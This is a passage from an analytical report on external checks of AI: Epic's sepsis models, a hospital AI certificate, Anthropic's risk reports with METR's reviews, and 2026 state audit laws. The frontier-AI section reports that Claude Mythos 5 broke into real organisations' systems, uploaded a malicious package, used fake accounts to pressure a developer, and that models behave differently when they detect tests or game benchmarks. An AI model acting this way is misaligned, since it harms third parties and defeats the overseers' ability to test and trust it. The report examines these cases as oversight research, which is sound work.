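The last figure offers little reassurance, because 93 percent of all stays involved no sepsis, so software that never sent an alert would have scored 93 percent. The positive predictive value matters more to a nurse. It means staff would have had to check about eight patients to find one with sepsis, even if they responded only to the first alert for each patient.

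Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic had identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model was therefore trained to predict which cases doctors would recognise and when. It also used antibiotic orders as an input, so it could raise a patient's score because a doctor was already treating an infection, producing an accurate warning that didn't help the doctor much.

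A second Michigan study tested how much this mattered. When the researchers counted scores from the whole hospital stay, the model ranked a patient with sepsis above one without it 87 percent of the time, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors'* (2024). The figure fell to 62 percent when they used only data from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. For scores from before treatment began, it was 47 percent, slightly worse than a coin flip.

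### Epic's reply

Epic said the 2021 study had used a low threshold suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one. It also said that hospitals have to tune the model before using it and that customers can see its formula and accuracy data.

The point about the threshold is a weak defense of the model. A higher threshold would have reduced false alarms, but the model had already missed two-thirds of the sepsis cases and would have missed at least as many with a higher threshold. The threshold also doesn't affect the AUC, which compares patients' scores directly.

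Epic's point about tuning is stronger, because results vary between hospitals. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs from 0.54 to 0.72 for the original model across 11 sets of results, nine of them from a single study of nine hospitals. But all 11 were below the range Epic had reported, and the combined estimate was 0.65.

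Epic also said that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The researchers had complained that it identified only 7 percent of sepsis patients whom clinicians had missed. These seem to be the same patients, since 183 is 7 percent of 2,552. Whether finding them justifies about 6,000 false alarms depends on how many of them earlier treatment would have helped and what staff would otherwise have done with their time, neither of which the AUC measures.

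Epic's figures were close to outside results for one of its other tools but much higher for another. Patel and colleagues also examined its deterioration index, which predicts whether a patient will need intensive care or die. Outside studies gave it a combined AUC of 0.79, and Epic's own results averaged 0.80. For a tool that predicts which patients are near the end of life, the outside figure was 0.76 and Epic's was 0.89. A hospital with only Epic's documents couldn't have known which of these claims to trust.

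### The redesigned model

Epic released a new sepsis model in 2022. According to *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2022), the company began work on it in February 2021, four months before the Michigan study came out, so the study's publication can't have prompted the redesign. The new model uses an international definition of sepsis called Sepsis-3, and hospitals can train it on their own patients' data.

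In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested Epic's updated model on 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original model on the same patients. Epic's own tests had produced 0.83 to 0.86, according to figures its staff gave the researchers in an online meeting, so this time the company's self-assessment was accurate. The result is especially convincing because Wong and Singh had also worked on the 2021 study that criticised the original model.

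The new model still produces many false alarms. When Wong and colleagues set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases, only 13 to 26 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis. That threshold ranged from a score of 14 at one site to 37 at another, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

The 60 percent figure also excludes patients who developed sepsis within an hour of arrival and before having a blood count, because the model can't give reliable scores that early without one. These patients made up 30 percent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model caught 60 percent of the remaining 70 percent, it gave a warning in about 42 percent of cases overall. No alert could give much warning of sepsis that begins within an hour of arrival, though.

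Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, tested the model before deciding whether to use it. For more than five months the software calculated scores without showing them to clinicians, so the alerts couldn't change the treatment the researchers were studying. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, report AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94 for the same scores under three standard definitions of sepsis. At a threshold that balanced misses against false alarms, the model caught 82 percent of Sepsis-3 cases, and 11 percent of the patients it flagged had sepsis.

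Results can also depend on what the researcher counts. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) analysed 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals in two ways. The usual method gives each patient one score. For patients with sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest of the whole stay. This produced an AUC of 0.86, and the model flagged 650 of the 1,049 sepsis cases in advance.

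The researchers then checked, hour by hour, whether the latest scores predicted sepsis in the next eight hours. This is closer to what a nurse needs to know when an alert arrives. The AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one, compared with about six under the first method. These hospitals hadn't trained the model on their own patients, which probably made the result worse. When Wong and colleagues checked each score from the locally trained versions against the next four hours, they found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.86. Still, a vendor could honestly report an AUC of 0.86 for software that performs much worse at the bedside.

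There is little evidence that either model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues mention one study in which the odds of death from sepsis were 44 percent lower after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. But the study compared patients before and after the change, and staff paying more attention to sepsis may have diagnosed milder cases, which would lower the death rate without saving anyone.

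Outside tests also didn't lead every hospital to replace the original model quickly. Michigan's own hospital used it for alerts until switching in November 2024, more than three years after its researchers published their results. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new model, but more than 100 organisations still used the original. Some may have had good reasons, such as the work of retraining, but the new model did better at all four sites where Wong and colleagues compared the two.

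### How the Joint Commission came to certify AI use

In June 2025 the Joint Commission (2025) announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit founded by clinicians, to write guidance and develop a certificate. CHAI had about 3,000 member organisations, including hospital groups, technology companies, start-ups and patient advocates, and any organisation could join. The members that sell health AI and the hospitals that buy it know how the tools work in practice, but they also have reasons to prefer standards that are easy to meet. The number of members is little indication of which ones have the most influence.

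The two organisations published their guidance in September 2025. The Joint Commission had first held a meeting with groups from across health care and surveyed the hospitals it accredits about what would help them. Joint Commission and CHAI's *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)* has seven elements:

1. Policies for AI, and a group of staff responsible for overseeing it and updating the hospital's board.
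2. Privacy for patients, and notice where appropriate when AI directly affects their care.
3. Data security, including limits on what vendors can do with patient data.
4. Continuing checks on how well each tool works.
5. Voluntary, confidential reporting of AI safety problems to an independent organisation.
6. Assessment of risks and bias, before and after a tool comes into use.
7. Training for staff on the tools they use and the tools' limits.

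The fourth element is the most relevant to the sepsis model. Before buying a tool, a hospital should ask how the vendor tested it and whether the vendor will test it on patients like the hospital's own. After buying it, the hospital should regularly test the tool's performance and report continuing errors to its leaders and the vendor. Tools that influence clinical decisions need more frequent checks than those that help with paperwork. A hospital that followed this advice with the original sepsis model could have found the same problem as the Michigan researchers.

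But the guidance sets no minimum accuracy and no timetable for testing. It also lets hospitals rely on monitoring dashboards supplied by vendors, so the company that made a tool could be the one checking it. HIT Consultant (2025) reports that hospitals can interpret the advice on local testing and monitoring flexibly. CHAI's chief executive, Brian Anderson, said the aim was to make responsible use practical for health systems whatever their size or resources. This aim is sensible, because a small rural hospital may have no data scientists, but the flexibility makes it hard to know what a certified hospital has done.

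The certificate followed on 1 June 2026, according to Coronis Health's *First of Its Kind*. A few days earlier, CHAI had published "playbooks" with practical steps for hospitals that want to earn the certificate. Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations* reports that the standards cover governance, data management, risk and bias, monitoring, training, and openness with patients. Applicants don't need the Joint Commission's ordinary accreditation.

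It is unclear what the certificate costs or who pays for it. Applicants pay for the Joint Commission's other reviews. For example, the Commission requires a $1,700 deposit before it will schedule a visit, according to one set of application instructions. If the AI certificate works the same way, the Commission will depend on fees from the hospitals it certifies, as it does in its main business.

### The first certified hospital group

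Hackensack Meridian Health, New Jersey's largest hospital network, announced in July 2026 that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. Its chief digital officer, Joel Klein, described the review in Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026).

The assessor used "tracers", a method from the Joint Commission's ordinary hospital inspections. In a tracer, the assessor picks one AI tool from the hospital's list and follows it from purchase to daily use. At Hackensack Meridian, the assessor asked for the vendor's contract, the data the hospital had used to evaluate the tool, the steps it had taken to introduce the tool and its risk assessment. The assessor chose a long, complicated contract with a major corporate partner.

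The assessor then asked staff whether they followed the tool without question, ignored it or even knew it existed. An emergency nurse said staff treated its output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count. These interviews are a strength of the method because a hospital can have an excellent policy that its ward staff haven't read.

This account comes from an executive of the organisation that passed. In its announcement, Hackensack Meridian Health (2026) lists the areas the Joint Commission evaluated, which all concern oversight, safeguards, processes and training. It publishes no error rates for its tools and no list of faults the assessor found, so patients can learn that the network monitors its AI but not how often the AI is wrong.

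### Procedures and performance

The certificate mainly checks a hospital's procedures. Hooper Lundy & Bookman (2026), a law firm, explains that it assesses whether organisations have good governance and responsible-use practices, and doesn't evaluate individual products or decide which uses are appropriate. Checking procedures rather than products is like auditing PIP's purchasing records rather than testing the silicone in its implants. But an assessor who reads a hospital's evaluation data comes closer to checking how well the AI performs than one who reads only the hospital's policies.

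How much an assessment reveals depends on what the assessor does with the data. Suppose a hospital still uses the original sepsis model. It has a committee, a risk assessment, trained nurses and a report showing an AUC of 0.80, based on scores from the whole hospital stay. An assessor who only checks that the report exists would be satisfied. Checking how well the model performs using only scores from before doctors act takes much more knowledge of statistics, but an assessor who did so would probably find the model close to useless.

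Another example is Wong and colleagues' advice that hospitals mute repeat alerts so that staff don't get several for the same patient. An assessor might reasonably count a muting policy as good practice, but can't tell from the paperwork whether it helps. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours, the AUC in their hour-by-hour analysis fell from 0.62 to 0.53. An early false alarm could silence a later correct one. A hospital would have to test the effect of its own policy.

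### The case for the certificate

Many hospitals skip basic checks. Wong and colleagues note that health systems commonly introduce sepsis prediction tools without testing them on their own patients, and the study's results show the risk of doing so. A certificate that requires a hospital to list its AI tools, name someone responsible for each and test the important ones would improve on this, even if the assessor never ran any software. Klein said hospitals were acquiring AI products very quickly, so even keeping an accurate list takes work.

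Local checks also suit this kind of software because each hospital needs to know how the model works on its own patients and at its own threshold. A national test of the sepsis model would have produced an average across hospitals. Each hospital has the data to run its own test, and it can repeat the test after an update and switch the tool off. Certification could encourage hospitals to run these checks where nobody else requires them.

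Shared reports of problems could help too. If a software update makes a tool worse, each hospital might see only a few odd cases, but an organisation that receives reports from many hospitals could notice the pattern. Confidentiality may make hospitals more willing to report. Joint Commission and CHAI also prefer voluntary reporting because they think it reduces the risk of new regulation that would hold back innovation.

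That last reason is less persuasive for patients than for the organisations involved. A hospital can decide not to report, and since the shared reports don't identify hospitals, patients can't find out where a problem happened. As with complaints about New York's hiring tools, a low number of reports would be poor evidence that problems are rare.

The certificate also has the same selection problem as hospital accreditation. Klein said Hackensack Meridian had managed AI carefully for years before the certificate existed. Such hospitals will probably be the first to apply, and the hospitals that most need to test their tools may never apply.

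### Legal effect and back-checks

The certificate appears to have no legal effect of its own. It is voluntary, and there is no sign that Medicare accepts it as proof that a hospital meets any federal requirement. That recognition, called deemed status, comes from the Joint Commission's separately approved hospital accreditation programme. The guidance behind the certificate is also non-binding, according to Yoo, Ratican and colleagues in *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*, an analysis by another law firm.

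Yoo and colleagues suggest that accreditors and regulators may come to expect hospitals to follow similar principles, and the National Law Review expects the guidance to inform future accreditation. If the Joint Commission added the AI standards to its main accreditation programme, hospitals that rely on that programme for Medicare payment would have a strong financial reason to meet them.

For now, the certificate has no legal effect and doesn't excuse a hospital from any government inspection, which limits the harm a weak certificate could do. But this also means the government has less reason to check the certifier's work than it has with hospital accreditation, and nobody appears to have announced such checks for the AI certificate.

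They would be fairly easy to design. A second team could choose a tool at a recently certified hospital, take a random sample of patient records and count the cases the tool had missed, using only scores from before staff acted. It could then compare its count with the hospital's monitoring reports. The team and the hospital would first have to agree on a definition of sepsis, since changing the definition alone moved the AUC from 0.85 to 0.94 at Mass General Brigham.

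## Frontier developers that assess themselves and invite reviewers

A hospital that doubts its sepsis software can test it on its own patients' charts, but outsiders can't do the same with a frontier developer's newest models, some of which only the company's staff use. Developers therefore assess these models themselves, publish some of the results and invite outside reviewers to comment. In August 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by acting against its intentions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this claim in October and agreed with it, but found much of the supporting argument inadequate.

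### What developers publish about their own models

A system card accompanies a new model and describes the developer's tests, the model's behaviour and the risks the developer found. A risk report is broader and gives the developer's estimate, with reasons, of how likely its models are to cause a catastrophe.

Anthropic tried the second format in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that the risk from models in use that summer was "very low, but not fully negligible". The company published the report with two reviews, one by its own staff and one by METR.

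Anthropic's August 2026 report runs to 186 pages and covers February to July. It raised the rating for misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an ai.rud.is blog post on the report's security findings.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides the case on misalignment into eight claims. The first is that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", so they would struggle to do great harm unnoticed. Other claims are about how the models tend to behave. The company considers it very unlikely that a model has a severe, unnoticed fault that affects its behaviour everywhere. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, a review of the current models' training, and tests of their behaviour. It also argues that safeguards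 would probably prevent a catastrophe if a model did misbehave.

Anthropic lists several ways this could be wrong. It may underestimate its models' covert capabilities and how often they detect that they are being tested. Abilities and tendencies could also change suddenly as models get larger.

Anthropic also sets the thresholds at which a risk requires stronger precautions. Since its previous report it had changed two of them, for AI that automates AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. There can be good reasons to update thresholds in such a fast-moving field, but Anthropic chose both the old and new ones itself, whereas Medicare sets a minimum for hospital accreditors' standards.

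### How outside reviewers take part

Developers usually give reviewers access under individually negotiated contracts, and the public rarely sees the terms. Brundage and colleagues say developers can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessor publishes. METR discloses more of its terms than most reviewers do, and those terms have varied a lot.

For a review in March 2026, Anthropic showed METR an unredacted report and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions (METR, 2026). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. It covered the AI agents they used internally from 16 February to 16 March. For the October review, METR's team saw only the internal version of Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic could veto publication or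 redact any part of the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing the company's comments.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced "employee-like access" for a METR team in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a month after the company promised stronger outside assessment and signed a White House accord with a similar pledge. Six METR employees now have desks and equipment at Anthropic and can use its internal tools. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that they can publish their conclusions without a company veto. But Anthropic can require them to remove some sensitive information, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

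In November, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could disclose the redactions and describe them in general terms. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing, but they can't check whether it supports the conclusions. Its absence matters more because, according to METR, much of it had several plausible interpretations.

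### Where METR and Anthropic agreed and disagreed

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their October review for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk in July 2026, but they based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and much less on the company's safeguards or its training of the models to behave well. They called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

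The internal version of the report included examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

It may seem unimportant why the reviewers agreed, as long as they did. But the reasons affect what happens when models improve. As a rough model, a catastrophe requires an AI model to attempt something very harmful, be able to do it, and get past the safeguards:

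*risk = chance of an attempt × chance it is able × chance the safeguards fail*

Suppose a company and a reviewer agree that the current model has a 2 percent chance of being able to cause a catastrophe, but the reviewer has much less faith in the training and safeguards.

| Invented example | Attempt | Able | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk if "able" rises to 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company | 1% | 2% | 20% | 0.004% | 0.1% |
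| Reviewer | 20% | 2% | 60% | 0.24% | 6% |

Both estimates are below 1 percent now, but for the more capable model only the reviewer's is alarming. METR's agreement about the July models therefore offers little reassurance about their successors. Capability is also getting harder to measure. According to ai.rud.is, the task-based tests that Anthropic relied on to judge whether its models could automate research have saturated, meaning the models score too near the top for the tests to measure further progress.

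METR has disagreed with Anthropic more openly on automated research. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic put the risk of catastrophe from such research at very low. METR said in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support that conclusion. Anthropic prepared changes, which METR (2026) expected to see in the public version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. An invited reviewer can therefore criticise a developer in public and get a document changed, although improving a report's argument does not necessarily make the model safer.

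### Whether METR is independent

METR is funded by donations, so Anthropic can't punish it by withholding a fee. However, METR acknowledges that AI companies have given it access to models and free usage, which it needs for its research. It has also disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that hosts some of those employees too. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. Gyges argues that rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR from auditing Anthropic. He also thinks METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has.

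The point about authority is hard to answer because Anthropic chose METR and can end the arrangement. That makes METR's work there third-party assessment rather than independent evaluation. The social ties are also a concern, but METR's published criticisms suggest that the ties haven't made it uncritical. METR might still have been harsher without them, or if it didn't need access to the next model.

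### Bad news that Anthropic published about itself

The best evidence for self-assessment comes from companies that publish findings against their own interest. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems. An outside partner, Irregular, had built the tests, in which a model has to break into a practice target and find a hidden piece of text. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software, and fifteen systems installed it.

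Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from different points in the incident and edited the evidence to make it clearer that the systems were real. The model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but its behaviour didn't meaningfully change until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that its models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let them continue the task. It admitted that it had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its tests before release, and that it couldn't find a single root cause.

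This is a good example of self-assessment, because an outsider with only the public version of the model could not have done these experiments, and the company used them to replace a flattering explanation with a less flattering one. But Anthropic had already given Congress the flattering explanation, in a letter saying that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration. It later walked back the letter. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that this could have been handled better.

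The company's first search had also missed an incident from January. Staff found it in August while collecting transcripts to give to METR, so the outside investigation helped even before it began. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar severity. That is fairly reassuring about incidents of this kind, though Claude could have overlooked the same things when reviewing other transcripts as it did during the incidents. Anthropic's risk report also includes a review by Claude, which could have missed similar things.

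### What disclosures say about what stays hidden

Anthropic may have had little choice about disclosing the incidents, because it had notified the organisations its models broke into and any of them could have gone public. Its account also doesn't show what share of its bad findings it publishes. If one developer finds 10 serious problems and another finds 40, and each publishes eight, the public sees the same number from both, although the first has disclosed 80 percent and the second 20 percent.

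In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz found the August risk report candid, "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". An evaluator inside the company could test that presumption by drawing a random sample of internal incident records and checking how many appear in the public reports. METR's new access might make such a back-check possible.

However, a company can't disclose what it hasn't found. Anthropic disclosed in its August report that one of its safety filters had a gap that no one at the company noticed for eleven months. A pseudonymous writer on AI, nostalgebraist, similarly argued that the system card for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4, would have looked much the same if the model had been deceptive and the company's checks had missed it.

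How worrying this is depends on how often the checks would catch a bad model. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a new model is dangerously deceptive, and good models always pass. If the checks catch 90 percent of deceptive models, a pass lowers the chance to about 1 percent. If they catch only 20 percent, a pass lowers it to about 8 percent, and the company has learned very little. Back-checks give at least a rough estimate of the catch rate for hospital accreditors. No comparable estimate exists for tests of deception in AI models, because nobody has a set of naturally deceptive models to try them on. Researchers can train deceptive models on purpose, as Anthropic has done for its risk reports, but those may be easier to catch.

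### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to show how much confidence an audit deserves. Auditors at higher levels see more of the company's private information and accept fewer of its claims without checking them. They may examine a model's internal workings, training records, computing use and management decisions, and interview staff.

| Level | What the auditor relies on | What the result can support | Status in January 2026 |
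|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Largely information from the company | Conclusions mainly about a particular system | The best current practice |
| AAL-2 | More private information and less reliance on company statements | A broader judgment of risks across the company | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | More direct verification than at AAL-2 | Greater confidence, including about subtle errors | Not yet feasible |
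| AAL-4 | The fewest untested assumptions | Enough confidence to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

METR's October review doesn't fit neatly into any of these levels. It considered risks across Anthropic, which is more typical of AAL-2, but relied on a single document that Anthropic wrote. That dependence matters more, so AAL-1 is a generous rating. The November assessment of AI research drew on extensive private data and comes closer to AAL-2, even though readers can't see most of that data. Neither review could have ruled out deception by Anthropic. Nothing suggests that Anthropic deceived METR, but an audit at this level would be unlikely to reveal it.

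### Why AI is harder to audit than a hospital

A hospital changes little in the 60 days between an accreditor's visit and a state inspector's, but an AI developer may have newer models before a review of its current ones is published. METR's review of Anthropic's July models came out in late October, and by September the company was testing two newer ones, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding and to treat the finding as expired once an assumption fails. They suggest periodic reviews of things that change slowly, such as management, along with automatic monitoring of the models and extra reviews after a major release or incident. In a June progress report, METR (2026) also argued for checking a whole company periodically instead of one model at release. This would also cover models that the company never releases.

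Hospital inspectors also have a long list of written requirements, even if they differ in how they apply them. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that auditing AI companies is premature. Companies rarely make standardised claims about risk that someone could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. A model can do well on a company's alignment benchmarks because its training taught it to game them. Cotra therefore thinks the evidence needs to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and develop standards. If she is right, Anthropic's redactions are a more serious problem than they would be in a mature field, where readers could at least trust that the auditor had applied a known test.

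Test results also depend on the software and tools around a model. Anthropic's models broke into real systems because a test gave them internet access by mistake and ran without the safeguards that ship with released models. The company says one of those safeguards, a filter on cyberattacks, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. So an audit of the model alone might overstate the danger to customers. It could also understate it, because a customer may connect the model to tools the auditor never tried.

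The most troublesome difference is that a model may behave differently when it notices it is being tested. This was METR's main worry about Anthropic's alignment tests in its March review (METR (2026)). Hospital staff also seem to be more careful during inspections, but inspectors can read patient records from the rest of the year. Auditors could likewise read records of a model's ordinary use, but these may contain few of the rare, dangerous situations that auditors care about most. Someone usually has to stage those situations to see how the model acts in them.

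Anthropic encountered this problem when it built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 percent of the time. The two newer models did so about 30 percent of the time, and only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. Anthropic is therefore cautious about predicting what the newer models would do in a real system, although it suspects that better training explains much of the improvement.

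During a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer into approving malicious code. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the institute and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they had tested. They disagree about whether newer models behave better because of their training or because they notice they are being tested. The newer models are safer if training explains the improvement, but if they are noticing the test, the improvement may disappear in real use. A better score on the same test wouldn't show which explanation is right.

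AI auditors have the advantage of being able to rerun a model, as Anthropic's researchers did with Mythos 5. The researchers also looked inside the model for signs that it didn't believe what it was writing, but this has produced only weak evidence so far.

### Too few qualified evaluators

Anthropic says an evaluator needs expertise in how tests of frontier models can go wrong, and shouldn't hold shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. Few organisations meet both conditions. Besides METR, Anthropic is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several others, including the AI company Hugging Face. EconoTimes reports that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Specialist firms also make serious mistakes, as Irregular's misconfigured tests showed.

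Brundage and colleagues suggest that small auditors form consortia or subcontract the parts they can't do, and that the field set up an accreditation programme with different tiers and specialties. This could increase the supply of auditors, but accreditation is only useful if somebody competent checks them. So far, METR has written most of the detailed outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, and Anthropic has also engaged it to investigate the four incidents. That investigation was initially to last eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. If METR misread the evidence, a second team would need similar access from Anthropic to find out.

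## The audit laws and pledges of 2026

METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports because Anthropic invited it to. In 2026, Illinois required yearly outside audits of the largest frontier developers, California wrote rules for AI auditors, and six companies promised the White House they would hire auditors. Under all of these arrangements, the company still chooses its auditor, and neither state provides for back-checks.

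### Illinois: a compulsory audit from 2028

The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) by 52 votes to 5 in the Senate and 110 to 0 in the House (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. California and New York already had safety and reporting rules for large AI developers, but Illinois was the first state to require an independent audit (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the audits begin a year later.

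The audit duty applies to companies that have used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train a model and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. From January 2028, each must publish a "frontier AI framework" describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The Act defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its developer's control. Each company must also publish a report on each new model and send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally.

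The audit report must state whether the company substantially complied with these duties, explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. It must also disclose the auditor's methods, the kind of information the auditor saw, and any conflicts of interest.

This is mainly an audit of procedures, because the company writes the framework and sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. A framework might require biologists to test each new model, and require the company to delay release if the model scores above 80. An auditor can report that the company skipped the test or released a model that scored 85. But if even dangerous models are unlikely to score above 60, the company can comply and still release one, and the Act doesn't require the auditor to judge the threshold. The review of internal controls could reveal more. At Boeing, an auditor who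 asked how certifiers' concerns reached the FAA might have discovered that some never did.

The developer chooses and pays the auditor, so what the Act calls an "independent audit" is a third-party assessment. The fee can't depend on the findings, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. This excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer, but it may not exclude one that also sells the developer consulting, because the Act doesn't define a financial interest. The Act also doesn't limit how many years a developer can keep the same auditor, so an auditor who wants the next contract has much the same reason to be lenient as Gujarat's pollution auditors had under the old system.

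The auditor's right to information improves on invited reviews. The developer must provide all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. These limits protect valuable secrets, but an auditor without notes will struggle to defend a disputed finding, and a second auditor will struggle to repeat the work. The Act doesn't expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or run the models.

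Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The developer makes the redactions itself to protect trade secrets or security, and must describe and justify them. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency also get access to the report "with redactions". The Act gives them no express right to the full version, though the Attorney General might obtain it in a lawsuit.

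The Attorney General can sue a developer that skips the audit, fails to publish the report or breaks its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a company with $500 million in annual revenue, $1 million is 0.2 percent of revenue. This is more than the $300,000 to $600,000 that Brundage and colleagues estimated for the lightest kind of audit, so skipping the audit would save little money. But breaking a framework to release an important model on time could easily be worth more than $3 million.

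The Act sets no penalty for a careless auditor. It protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report violations to the Attorney General, and it requires developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. These employees could contradict a favourable audit if they know the auditor missed something.

### California: rules for auditors, but no duty to hire one

StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026) reports that Governor Gavin Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organisations (IVOs) if they have shown expertise in assessing AI risks. Neither law requires companies to hire an auditor.

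AB 1405 (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) requires the Government Operations Agency to open the register by 1 January 2029. From that date, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. A covered audit assesses the controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law.

The independence rules are more specific than those in Illinois. A registered auditor can't take a job if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair its independence, though an ordinary audit fee doesn't count. It also can't audit its own work. A consulting firm that designed a client's test for bias couldn't later audit that test, but it might still be able to audit something else for the same client. Individual auditors can't negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or audit work they were responsible for at the client in the previous 12 months.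 An earlier version of the bill would also have stopped them from joining the client for 12 months after the audit. The enacted version drops that restriction, so an auditor could start discussing a job with the client as soon as the audit ends.

The audit report must cover the results and the evidence for them, possible remedies for any deficiencies, and material gaps in the auditor's access. Reporting those gaps is useful because it at least documents when a client withholds records. But the auditor gives the report to the client, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it.

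Auditors must keep their supporting records for 10 years, which would make back-checks possible, but the law relies on complaints instead. Anyone can report misconduct, and the agency may then investigate, remove the auditor from the register and refer the case to the Attorney General. New York City's experience with hiring software suggests complaints will be rare, since outsiders can't spot a bad audit in a report they haven't seen. The best-informed complaints would probably come from an audit firm's employees, whom the law protects from retaliation.

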